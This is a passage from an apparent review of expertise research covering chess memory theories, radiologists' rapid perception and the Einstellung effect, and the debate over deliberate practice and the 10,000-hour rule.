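Two groups replied in the same journal in 2000. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, answered the argument about contrived tasks by pointing out that a skill learned for one purpose can help with another. Players learn patterns to find good moves, and they use the same patterns when a psychologist asks them to rebuild a board. This answers the objection well, and CHREST shows that it can work in practice. The program studies games without being trained for a memory test, and a version with a net of 300,000 nodes recalled about 85% of the pieces in real positions, compared with about 90% for masters.

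Simon and Gobet also denied that the hypothesis was new. De Groot had written in 1946 that masters perceive a position in large, meaningful units, and early chunking programs already used relations such as attack and defence to direct attention. Their more serious objection was that a theory based only on the material can't explain the effects of study time. A shuffled board contains the same constraints however long a master studies it, yet he will remember far more after five minutes than after five seconds. To explain why he remembers so little after a brief look, Vicente and Wang would have to add assumptions about the size of short-term memory and the speed of learning, which process theories already include.

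Another complaint was that researchers could decide which constraints counted after seeing the results. But chunking theory had also been adjusted to fit results. In one of Chase and Simon's experiments, players tried to remember sequences of moves, some from real games and others random but legal. Stronger players did better on both, although Chase and Simon had expected skill to make no difference on the random ones. Vicente and Wang counted this against the theory. Simon and Gobet replied that Chase and Simon had misjudged what their own theory predicted. They argued that the players, who had 30 seconds to study the starting position and then five seconds for each move, had enough time to store at least half the moves in long-term memory. This is plausible, but they were explaining a known result, and nobody had run the program beforehand to see what it predicted.

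Ericsson, Kintsch and the medical expertise researcher Vimla Patel defended long-term working memory theory. They argued that experts develop ways of storing and retrieving information for their real tasks, and that these methods carry over to artificial memory tests. The theory could also explain why the experts' advantage changes with the speed of presentation, the instructions and the type of test. They accused Vicente and Wang of misrepresenting facts in arguing against the theory.

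In *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, Vicente (2000) replied that no other theory of expert recall used an abstraction hierarchy to describe the environment. He argued that the process theories had not met the burden of proof for their claims about mental mechanisms. He also called for a unified theory that gave equal weight to the person and the environment.

Much of this disagreement was about what a theory should explain. An account of the structure in chess positions and an account of how players store them can both be true, and Simon had written in 1969 that people's behaviour largely reflects their surroundings and goals. CHREST also includes a description of the chess environment, since it learns from a set of games. However, it learns the patterns that are common in those games, while Vicente and Wang's hierarchy identifies the patterns that are relevant to winning.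 Masters place their pieces for good reasons, so in their games these are usually the same patterns. To find out whether frequency or relevance matters more, researchers need material in which the common patterns differ from the relevant ones, or for which the theories at least predict different results.

### Gobet and Waters's test

Vicente and Wang had suggested choosing the pieces at random as well as shuffling their positions. Ordinary shuffled positions still use the pieces from a master's game after about 20 moves. A strong player may know, for example, that both queens are usually still on the board at that stage, and this could help him remember. With randomly chosen pieces, nothing about the position would reflect real games, so Vicente and Wang predicted that experts would have no advantage. Template theory predicted that they would keep a small one, because a few familiar patterns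 would still appear by chance.

Gobet and Waters gave this test to 36 active players: seven grandmasters, 12 masters and experts, ten moderate to strong club players and seven weak club players. They used five types of position, which averaged about 25 pieces. One type came unchanged from masters' games, and another was the usual shuffled kind. In the other three, they randomised the identity and location of a third, two-thirds or all of the pieces. One fully random example had three black knights and three white bishops, and broke the rule that each side has one king. Only about one in 34 fully random boards would contain exactly one king of each colour.

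Players saw five positions of each type on a computer. Each position appeared for five seconds, and players then had as long as they liked to rebuild it. The 20 random boards came before the five real ones. Because masters tend to dislike memorising random boards, the researchers offered a prize to the best player at each skill level.

They also ran CHREST on the same types of position, after training it on about 50,000 positions from masters' games. They chose four versions that recalled real positions as well as the four groups of players did, then compared them with the players on random boards. The version that matched the grandmasters had about 300,000 chunks, and the one that matched the masters and experts had about 15,000. This gap is another reason not to take estimates of a player's stock of chunks too literally.

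The table shows how many percentage points recall rose for every 100 points of rating. On the British rating scale used at the time, about 100 points separated an average club player from a grandmaster.

| Type of board | CHREST | Players |
|---|---|---|
| One-third random | 21.6 | 11.0 |
| Two-thirds random | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Shuffled pieces from a real game | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Fully random | 6.1 | 5.2 |

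Stronger players still had an advantage on fully random boards. After allowing for differences in age and visual memory, the advantage was 5.2 percentage points, or only about one and a quarter pieces. But it was more than three times its standard error, a measure of how far chance might shift the result. Gobet again had a stake in the outcome, but the result is more convincing because his opponents had proposed the experiment and stated in print what they expected.

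The advantage on fully random boards did not grow steadily with skill. Masters and experts recalled 16.3% of the pieces, grandmasters 14.8%, and the two weaker groups 13.7% and 12.0%. Age may have held the grandmasters back, since better players in the sample tended to be older and recall fell by about 2.6 percentage points per decade of age. Skill explained only about a tenth of the variation between players on these boards.

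Gobet and Waters checked several other explanations. Stronger players did not have better general visual memory or mouse skills, and they reported slightly less interest in the random boards. They did not put noticeably more pieces on wrong squares, so guessing can't explain their scores. Gobet and Waters accept that stronger players might simply identify the symbols for the pieces faster.

In defence of his and Wang's hypothesis, Vicente suggested that the familiar look of the board and pieces might itself be a constraint. Gobet and Waters object that weak players see the same boards and pieces as strong ones, so they should benefit equally. But strong players have usually spent more time with them, and that practice might help them take in the symbols more quickly, which would answer this objection. The defence would still weaken the hypothesis considerably, because familiarity with the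 shape of a knight has little to do with the goal of winning.

Vicente and Wang's other predictions were more accurate. They expected experts' advantage to shrink as positions lost structure, and the estimates followed that order. But the last three figures in the table are too close together to rank from this experiment, and template theory predicted the same order.

Template theory also led to a prediction that was far too high. When only a third of the pieces were random, CHREST predicted that grandmasters would recall 53% of the position, but they recalled 28%. Some players said afterwards that they had concentrated on one part of the board, such as the first row. When the researchers limited the program to two rows, its results came closer to those of the players. Concentrating on part of the board may explain the low recall, but the researchers adopted this explanation after seeing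 the data and had not systematically recorded what players did.

### Recall in field hockey

The constraint attunement hypothesis also says that experts must attend to the structure in the material. Weber and Brewer tested this in *Expert memory* (2003) with 24 field-hockey experts and 24 novices. Each person listened to six recorded descriptions of play, two each with high, moderate and low structure. Listeners could attend to the structure in only one description of each pair. The researchers expected structure to improve experts' recall only when they could attend to it, and to make little difference to novices. They found a significant interaction of this kind between structure, attention and expertise.

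Weber and Brewer called this the first direct support for the hypothesis, but noted that it also supported the corresponding part of template theory. In both theories, experts must notice familiar structure before it can help them. The study also provides little evidence about rapid storage, because participants saw the material for about 51 seconds on average, according to Sala and Gobet. That is long enough to learn six new chunks at eight seconds each.

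A later study, *The expert advantage in dynamic pattern recall persists* (2013), complicates the claim about attention. It used moving patterns of attackers and defenders, and experts recalled both groups better than novices did, even when they were not attending to them. Taking attention away made experts' recall of the defenders worse but did not change their recall of the attackers. Experts may therefore pick up some kinds of structure without deliberately looking for it. This is consistent with the hypothesis if being "attuned" doesn't require focused attention, but researchers would then need another way to tell when an expert is attuned.

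### Patterns and concepts

Some chess concepts cover many different arrangements of pieces. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* gives the example of a "bad bishop", which is blocked by its own side's pawns because they stand on squares of the colour it moves on. A black bishop on dark squares and a white bishop on light squares can both be bad, in positions that look nothing alike. A player who understands the idea can use it to organise either position, whereas CHREST has no such concept and can recognise only particular patterns of pieces.

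In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang gave 79 players a memory test for chess positions, a written test of openings and strategy, and a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They also asked how long the players had spent on study and casual games, and looked up how many tournament games they had played. Chess knowledge correlated with memory at 0.67, and still explained 16% of the differences in memory after the researchers accounted for experience.

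This fits Vicente and Wang's idea that plans and purposes help experts remember, but stored patterns could also explain it. Two players with equal experience may have learned very different amounts, and the one who learned more about strategy has probably stored more patterns too. Counting games and hours wouldn't measure either difference. An experiment that taught players new concepts without showing them new patterns would be a better test.

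Experts' memory clearly does not depend only on a few labels in short-term memory, and their advantage over novices does not disappear when material loses its goal-relevant structure. The constraint attunement hypothesis still helps predict where the advantage will be large, although its prediction for fully random chess boards was wrong. Template theory has the best record in chess, where many of its numerical predictions have been roughly right.

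It is less clear whether experts usually store new details in ready-made slots or through a learned skill of forming cues. Delaney thinks both explanations may be necessary, or that a new theory might replace them. He calls on researchers to turn long-term working memory theory into working models so they can compare its predictions directly with those of template theory.

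## Do these advantages appear outside chess, and what do experts miss?

Unlike a chess position, a power station keeps changing even when nobody touches the controls. In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) tested whether knowledge helps people remember such a system. He used DURESS, a computer simulation of a small plant in which two pumps send water through six valves into two heated reservoirs. The plant has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting the demand for water.

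Vicente's experts were 12 graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering. They had taken about five courses each in thermodynamics or related subjects, but they were not plant operators. His novices were 12 graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering. On a 20-question test of the relevant physics, the experts averaged 14.7 and the novices 9.6.

Everyone used two displays. The simpler one showed the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters, along with the temperature, volume and demand for each reservoir. The fuller one added the flows of water and heat, and diagrams of whether each reservoir should be gaining or losing them. If more water was entering a reservoir than leaving it, a sloping line showed that the level should rise. If the level stayed the same, a viewer could suspect a leak.

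Participants watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds, marked the final values of 34 quantities on blank scales, and described any fault they noticed. Some sequences showed normal operation, and others included a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. Vicente also made random sequences by combining readings from different runs, so the readings no longer obeyed the laws of physics.

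Experts' recall was more accurate than novices' by 5.3% of the scale on normal sequences, 3.0% on faulty ones and 1.7% on random ones. On a temperature scale that runs to 50 degrees, 5.3% is about 2.6 degrees. All three advantages were statistically significant, and so were the differences between them. The pattern is similar to the one in chess, including the small advantage on random material.

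Chess research had given no clear prediction for the faulty sequences, which were unfamiliar but physically possible. Vicente explained the result by noting that a fault breaks only one or two of the usual relations between readings, so experts can still use the rest. He developed this explanation into the constraint attunement hypothesis.

The experts' better memory did not clearly help them find faults. Their diagnoses were somewhat more accurate than the novices', but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study this small could easily have missed a real advantage. It was still large enough to detect the experts' advantage in memory, so a recall test may exaggerate how well someone can spot a fault. The fuller display made a much larger difference to diagnosis than expertise did. When participants had to name the exact type of event, 11 of the 12 experts and seven of the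 12 novices did better with it.

Another drawback of the simpler display was that participants' answers fitted the laws of physics about equally well whether or not the plant had obeyed them. Participants had to work out 18 of the 34 values, and probably filled in what a working plant would have produced. With the fuller display, their answers about the random sequences were less consistent with physics, as they should have been.

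### X-rays in a fifth of a second

Experts can remember some things in their field better than novices and others worse. Vicente cites a 1988 study by Myles-Worsley and two colleagues in which people with more radiological expertise were better at recognising abnormal X-rays they had seen before, but worse at recognising normal ones. He argues that this makes sense because radiologists look at X-rays to find abnormalities. They seem to retain less of an image when it shows nothing they need to report.

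Experienced radiologists can notice abnormalities in X-rays very quickly. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic experiment in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for a deliberate search. Experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. Their d′, which measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, was about 1, where 0 means guessing. A person with a d′ of 1 who makes both kinds of error equally often would catch about 69% of abnormal images and wrongly flag about 31% of normal ones.

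Kundel and Nodine propose that a radiologist compares an overall impression of the image with patterns stored in long-term memory, and that any mismatch directs the eyes to places worth a closer look. Beginners have to search most of the image. In a later study by Kundel and others, radiologists looked at the location of two-thirds of the cancers within a second of seeing a mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Chase and Simon's similar account of chess, recognition suggests what to examine and a slower search follows.

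Bilalić and colleagues turned chest X-rays upside down to test how much the impression depends on a familiar layout. They compared 16 radiologists, who had each read more than 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students. With 200 milliseconds to view each image, the radiologists did better on upright images than on inverted ones, while the students were guessing on both. With 500 milliseconds, the radiologists improved only on the upright images. The two durations used different sets of X-rays, so some of the improvement could have come from easier images.

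In another experiment, a cue showed participants where to look, and they judged only whether that small patch contained a nodule, a rounded spot that can indicate cancer. Radiologists again did better than students, but turning the image upside down made no difference. The familiar layout apparently helps radiologists decide where to look more than identify what they find there. Chess masters similarly lose part of their advantage when a position is reflected from left to right.

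Radiologists may also take in where a nodule is without trying to. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, nodules shown for 200 milliseconds drew radiologists' attention even when the nodules were irrelevant to the task. They did not have this effect on people without radiological training. When the task was to find nodules, radiologists detected 64% and the untrained people 49%, so the radiologists still missed about a third.

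Some first impressions are not tied to a place in the image. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) gave 23 radiologists a momentary look at mammograms. Some came from women whose scans had been reported as normal but who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists could tell these scans from those of healthy women at better than chance, even when the scans contained no visible sign of cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* distinguishes this signal from the kind that guides the eyes to a lesion. This signal may come from the texture of the whole breast.

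In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists' first impressions were about as accurate after half a second as with no time limit, while untrained people performed at chance either way. People can learn at least a basic form of this ability. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports that, after brief training, 20 people with no medical background could pick out abnormal images of tissue in half a second.

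These impressions are too unreliable to serve as a check on their own. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists, who rated the same mammograms on two occasions after half-second views. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, only 13 scored at least 0.6, and none reached 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31. A radiologist who feels that something is wrong with a scan has some reason to look again, but not having that feeling is weak evidence that the scan is normal.

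### A familiar solution that hides a better one

Recognition can also lead people away from the best answer. In the Einstellung effect (from the German for "attitude" or "mental set"), a solution that comes to mind quickly stops a person from finding a better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes the 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins that made the effect famous. Luchins asked people to measure out water using three jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

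After solving five problems with this method, most people kept using it even when there was a shorter one. For example, the long method can measure 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3, but so can subtracting 3 from 23. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve. Of those who had practised the long method, 64% failed to solve it, compared with only 5% of a group who had not.

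Solving five jug problems doesn't make someone an expert, so in *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet looked for the effect in strong chess players. They asked the players to find the shortest win in a position where White could win in five moves by a "smothered mate", a well-known trick in which White gives up the queen to make an opposing piece block its own king's escape. White could also win in three moves by a less familiar route.

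Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but still allowed the shorter win. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table shows how many players found the shorter win.

| Players | Number | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
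| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (rated 2000 to 2199) | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

Every stronger player who had missed the shorter win found it once the smothered mate was impossible, so they all had the necessary knowledge. Bilalić and colleagues compared the stronger players' results in the first version with the weaker players' results in the second. International Masters did about as well as Class A players, Masters about as well as Class B, and Candidate Masters no better than average players. The researchers concluded that the familiar solution had lowered performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. A player with that advantage would normally expect to score about 97 points in 100 games.

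This estimate is rough, because the groups were small and Candidate Masters and average players may not have been equally far from a solution, even though both scored zero. But a second experiment gave a similar figure with four positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move. When a familiar but inferior move was available, grandmasters and International Masters answered correctly 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Without the familiar move, Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%.

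Another experiment tested a rule of thumb instead of a winning trick. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw three positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop on a different square made the plan bad. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square, but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters chose the plan in the third position, and none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned it but dismissed it.

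In the smothered-mate position, all the players kept looking for a shorter win after their first idea, and those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of new groups of Candidate Masters to find out what players were doing in that time. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were looking for another solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for that mate. They spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win.

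This doesn't fully separate cause from effect, since a player who hasn't thought of a solution has little reason to look at its squares. But moving one bishop to rule out the smothered mate changed the result. Players who saw only this version looked about equally at both sets of squares at first, and all of them found the shorter win. They took 37 seconds on average, compared with 78 for a similar group who had already seen the version with the smothered mate.

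Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also found that familiar moves held players' attention, except when the familiar move was a blunder. In that case, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. This probably happens only when the blunder is fairly easy to see. In one of the four positions from *Inflexibility of Experts*, the familiar move led by force to a lost game, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters found the right move, their worst result on any position.

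### A gorilla in a lung scan

Radiologists have a related problem called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another. They can also miss something large when they are looking for something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe demonstrated this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search for lung nodules in CT scans, which consist of many cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan.

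Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. All the radiologists could see it when the researchers asked them to look again, so it was not too faint. They had missed it while searching for small round spots.

The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training. None of them noticed the gorilla, and they found only 12% of the nodules, compared with 55% for the radiologists. Training clearly helped the radiologists find nodules, but whether it helped them notice the gorilla is less certain. Four of the 49 people tested noticed it, all of them radiologists. If training made no difference, that split would occur by chance about one time in 20.

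Spotting a gorilla in a lung scan is an unusual test of medical skill, because radiologists don't have to do it in practice. Those in the study were doing what the researchers had asked. Ignoring irrelevant shapes helps radiologists search efficiently, but they often can't know in advance which unexpected objects will matter.

### Errors that look normal

Experts' stored patterns help them notice a machine's error only if the error conflicts with one of those patterns. If software reports "nothing found" on a scan with a faint tumour, and the scan also looks normal to the radiologist, nothing in the scan prompts her to look harder. Sheridan and Reingold's experiment with blunders suggests that a wrong answer resembling thousands of right ones may be harder to notice than an absurd one.

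Checkers can also miss errors they aren't looking for. A loan officer checking whether a program added up an applicant's income correctly may not notice that one of the payslips belongs to somebody else. She could look straight at the name, as the radiologists looked at the gorilla, while thinking only about the numbers. If she were asked to check more carefully, she might only add up the figures again.

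The chess experiments show that a sincere search for alternatives can be much narrower than the searcher believes. Machine advice might also produce an Einstellung effect, by putting a plausible answer in the checker's mind before she has considered others. The chess experiments do not establish this, because the players thought of the familiar solution themselves. Testing it requires experiments in which people such as radiologists receive suggestions from software.

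Experts may also overestimate how much their colleagues will notice. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other strong players both solutions of the smothered-mate position and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. For Candidate Masters they guessed 59%, although none had found it. Their guesses for Masters (74%) and International Masters (86%) were also far above the true figures of 18% and 50%. People who have seen an answer can easily believe that any competent person would find it, and a manager deciding how much checking a system needs could make the same mistake.

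Experts still did at least as well as less skilled people in the chess and gorilla experiments. Only radiologists saw the gorilla. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the smothered-mate position to several players weaker than Candidate Masters, all of whom missed the shorter win, so there was no sign that knowing less protected anyone. Among the stronger players, resistance to the effect rose steadily with skill. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility, and their results support this for chess.

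The reply is a good reason to choose an expert over a novice as a checker. But an organisation that relies on the check also needs to know how many errors will get through, and an expert who misses fewer than a novice may still miss too many. The Candidate Masters who all missed the shorter win were about three standard deviations above the average player. If ratings follow a bell curve, that puts them among the top one or two players in a thousand, and few organisations can hire only checkers who rank higher than that in their field.

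## How does practice produce expertise, and how much does it explain?

Most people who play chess for years never become strong enough to resist a familiar but inferior move. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) gave the best-known explanation of why some people keep improving while others level off. They argued that improvement depends on how much time a person spends on one kind of training, which they called deliberate practice.

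### What counts as deliberate practice

Deliberate practice is effortful training designed to improve particular aspects of performance, with feedback and repetition. The concept was modeled on music lessons, in which a violin teacher, for example, notices a weakness and sets exercises for the student to practice alone until the next lesson. The student has to concentrate, hear at once how each attempt went, and try again.

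Ericsson and colleagues distinguished deliberate practice from work and play. At work, people have to do their best straight away and mistakes have serious consequences, so they rely on methods they already know. Play has no goal beyond enjoyment. A batter may get only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, of which one or two test a particular weakness, but he can face several hundred in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher.

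Deliberate practice is tiring. Training studies found that its benefits declined after two hours a day, and that practising for more than about four hours added little. Ericsson and colleagues also claimed that deliberate practice isn't enjoyable in itself, but their evidence was weak. The violinists they studied gave practising alone 7.2 out of 10 for pleasure, slightly above the average for all the activities they rated.

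### Violinists and pianists in Berlin

The violinists were students at a music academy in West Berlin. Ten were "best" violinists, whom their professors had nominated as possible international soloists. Another ten were "good" violinists from the same department, and ten were training mainly to be music teachers in a department with lower entrance standards. The researchers matched the groups for age and sex. On average, the students were 23 years old and had started playing at about eight.

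Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they took up the violin. They also kept a diary for a week, recording each day in 15-minute intervals. According to the diaries, the best and good violinists practised alone for about 24 hours that week and the future teachers for about nine. The two stronger groups also slept about five hours more that week, partly in afternoon naps.

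The diaries showed no difference in practice between the best and good violinists, but their estimates of past practice differed. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an estimated average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras estimated an average of 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best students.

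A second study compared 12 expert pianists with 12 amateurs. By age 18, the experts had practised for an estimated 7,606 hours and the amateurs for 1,606. The experts were much better at tasks such as playing a different sequence with each hand. Pianists who had practised more still did better on these tasks after the researchers accounted for whether they were experts or amateurs.

The evidence that the best violinists had practiced more than the good ones comes entirely from their own recollections. When the students estimated their practice in a typical current week, their figures were about five hours higher than their diaries showed. The estimates still correlated well with the diaries (0.74), and all three groups overestimated by similar amounts. But nobody could check their estimates of childhood practice.

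The study also couldn't show that practice caused the differences in skill. A child who improves quickly may get more praise and better teachers, and practise more as a result. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had found only a relation between practice and performance, but still concluded that practice could largely account for differences between people. They rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in sport.

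### The 10,000-hour rule

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the violin study famous in his book *Outliers* (2008), which called 10,000 hours the "magic number" for expertise. The best violinists had averaged a little over 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, but some of them could have practised much less, and they were still students. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) write in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that there was no evidence for a magic number. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours. Gladwell's examples also included public performances and paid work, which are not deliberate practice.

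The number of hours of practice needed to become an expert varies widely even within one field. In a survey of a Buenos Aires chess club, players had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to become masters, as Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020). They also point out that Ericsson helped to spread the 10,000-hour rule by writing in the *Harvard Business Review* that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions.

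The ten-year figure is older. In 1973, Simon and Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster without about a decade of intense preparation. This is a better rule because it is only a rough minimum and doesn't imply that everyone who puts in the time will succeed.

### How training gets round ordinary limits

Ericsson and Lehmann (1996), in *Expert and Exceptional Performance*, proposed that long training adapts people as far as possible to the constraints of a task. It gives them skills, and sometimes physical changes, that let them get around limits that would stop untrained people.

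Fast typists must look at the next letter before they finish choosing a finger and pressing the key for the current one. Pianists in the 1993 study took about 420 milliseconds to press the correct one of two keys after a signal, and the experts were no faster than the amateurs. The winner of the 1923 world typing championship typed 147 words a minute. At five keystrokes per word, that is one keystroke every 82 milliseconds, about a fifth of the time the pianists took to press one key.

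Fast typists read ahead and start moving one finger while another is still pressing a key. This is why their advantage over slower typists is largest when successive letters fall to different hands, and smallest when the same finger has to type them. Tennis players facing a fast serve similarly watch the server's body and start to move before they could have reacted to the ball alone. Their reaction time may be ordinary, but it matters less because they have learned to anticipate.

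The body can adapt too. Endurance athletes have larger hearts than other people and more capillaries supplying blood to their muscles.

These adaptations help mainly with the task that required them. The expert pianists were no better than the amateurs at a general speed test that involved matching symbols to digits. Training for one musical task may not help much with another. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study that tested 16 pianists on sight-reading, or playing unfamiliar music without preparation. Hours of deliberate practice did not significantly predict sight-reading performance (a correlation of 0.32), but hours spent accompanying other musicians did (0.63). With only 16 pianists, the gap could be due to chance, but it could also be real, since accompanists often have to sight-read and soloists seldom do.

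A radiologist's skill may be just as narrow. Years of reading scans make her better at reading them, but may do less to help her notice when software has misread one.

### How much of the difference practice explains

The psychologists Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested the claim that practice largely accounts for differences in performance. Their *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014) combined 88 studies covering 11,135 participants. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) made small corrections to the figures.

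| Field | Participants | Variance explained (2014) | Variance explained (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | Under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

Variance measures how much people differ, as the average squared distance from the mean. The share of the variance in performance that practice explains is the square of the correlation between the two. For games, the original correlation was 0.51, so practice explained 26% of the variance.

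Suppose this correlation held for a group of chess players whose ratings had a standard deviation of 200 points. Someone who guessed that every player had the average rating would typically be wrong by about 200 points. Knowing how much each player had practised would reduce that typical error only to about 172 points.

A correlation of 0.51 is still strong by the standards of psychology. If practice and skill both follow bell curves, about two-thirds of the players who had practised more than average would also be better than average, compared with half if the two were unrelated.

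The figure describes how much of the difference in skill between players is explained by practice. It does not mean that about a quarter of a player's skill comes from practice. If every player in a study had practised for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have played well without it.

Macnamara and colleagues concluded that deliberate practice was important, but less important than Ericsson had argued. They suggested that intelligence, working memory and starting age might explain some of the remaining differences in performance. In one study of pianists, those with greater working memory capacity were better at sight-reading, even after the researchers accounted for practice. This advantage was as large among pianists with thousands of hours of practice as among beginners.

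Practice also explained more of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past (20%) than in studies that used diaries or other logs (5%). Successful people may remember practising more than they did. The studies that used logs could also have differed in other ways, such as the field they covered.

### The dispute over the definition

Ericsson objected that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. Macnamara and colleagues had included any structured activity intended to improve performance, whether a teacher or the performer designed it. Ericsson and Harwell complained that this included the hours nursing students spent in lectures and athletes spent watching their sport on television. In the study of athletes, those who competed at state level had watched their sport on television nearly twice as much as international athletes, but had received only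 about an eighth as much individual coaching. Adding these hours together could hide the effect of the coaching.

Ericsson and Harwell kept only results that met three conditions. The study had to measure superior performance that people could repeat, the practice had to aim at improving that performance, and the hours had to count only practice done alone or under individual supervision. In the 14 results that remained, the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, so practice explained 29% of the variance in performance.

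They then corrected for measurement error, since faulty memories and inconsistent test results usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction divides the explained variance by the reliability of each measure, where 1 means perfectly reliable. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61.

On this estimate, practice explains 61% of the variance, which would support a version of the 1993 claim. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. With a reliability of 0.8 for both measures, practice explains 46%. Whether practice explains most of the variance therefore depends on the reliability of the measures, which isn't known precisely.

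They also accuse Ericsson of changing his definition. In some papers, he wrote that a teacher had to design the practice, and in others that performers could design it themselves. In 2014, he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including his own study of darts players, which he cited that year as evidence for deliberate practice. Ericsson denied changing the definition in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), and listed five criteria that he said had defined the concept from the start.

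Ericsson was right that lectures and television are a poor test of his theory. But the violin study counted all the hours that students practised alone, apparently regardless of whether a teacher had designed the exercises. Ericsson and Harwell's own analysis provides little evidence that a teacher makes practice more effective. The correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice that included individual teaching and 0.51 for practice without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

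Their strongest argument is that total hours are a poor measure of how people practised. In one study they describe, older expert pianists had practised for an average of 57,739 hours and younger ones for 17,927. The older pianists played no better, and since starting their careers they had practised mainly to maintain their skill. Children can also practise without improving. Recordings of seven- to nine-year-olds showed them playing a piece through a few times without recognising their mistakes.

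### The violin study repeated

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. This time the interviewers did not know which group each student was in, and the students did not know there were groups. The researchers also asked separately about teacher-designed practice. The table shows average hours of practice by age 18.

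| Group | Berlin, practice alone | Cleveland, practice alone | Cleveland, teacher-designed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The less accomplished violinists had again practised much less than the others. But the best violinists had practised slightly less than the good ones, although this difference was not statistically significant. One of the best had practised for only 3,978 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the 1993 paper's claim that a person who has practised less cannot catch up with the best.

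Macnamara and Maitra found that practice alone explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original 1993 study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 48% came from comparing the future teachers with the other two groups combined. The test statistics in the 1993 paper give about 38% for all three groups. The replication therefore still found a smaller effect, but the difference is smaller than the first two figures imply. With 13 people in each group, the averages are uncertain by thousands of hours.

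Practice may explain less of the difference in performance among people who have all reached a high standard. The Cleveland students had succeeded in entering about eight competitions each, compared with about one in Berlin, so they may have been stronger players overall. *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) found that practice explained 18% of the variance in sports performance across all levels, but only 1% among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell reply that correlations shrink when everyone in a sample is exceptionally good. This is true, but the 1993 paper claimed that practice was closely related to performance even among the elite.

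### Early stars and later champions

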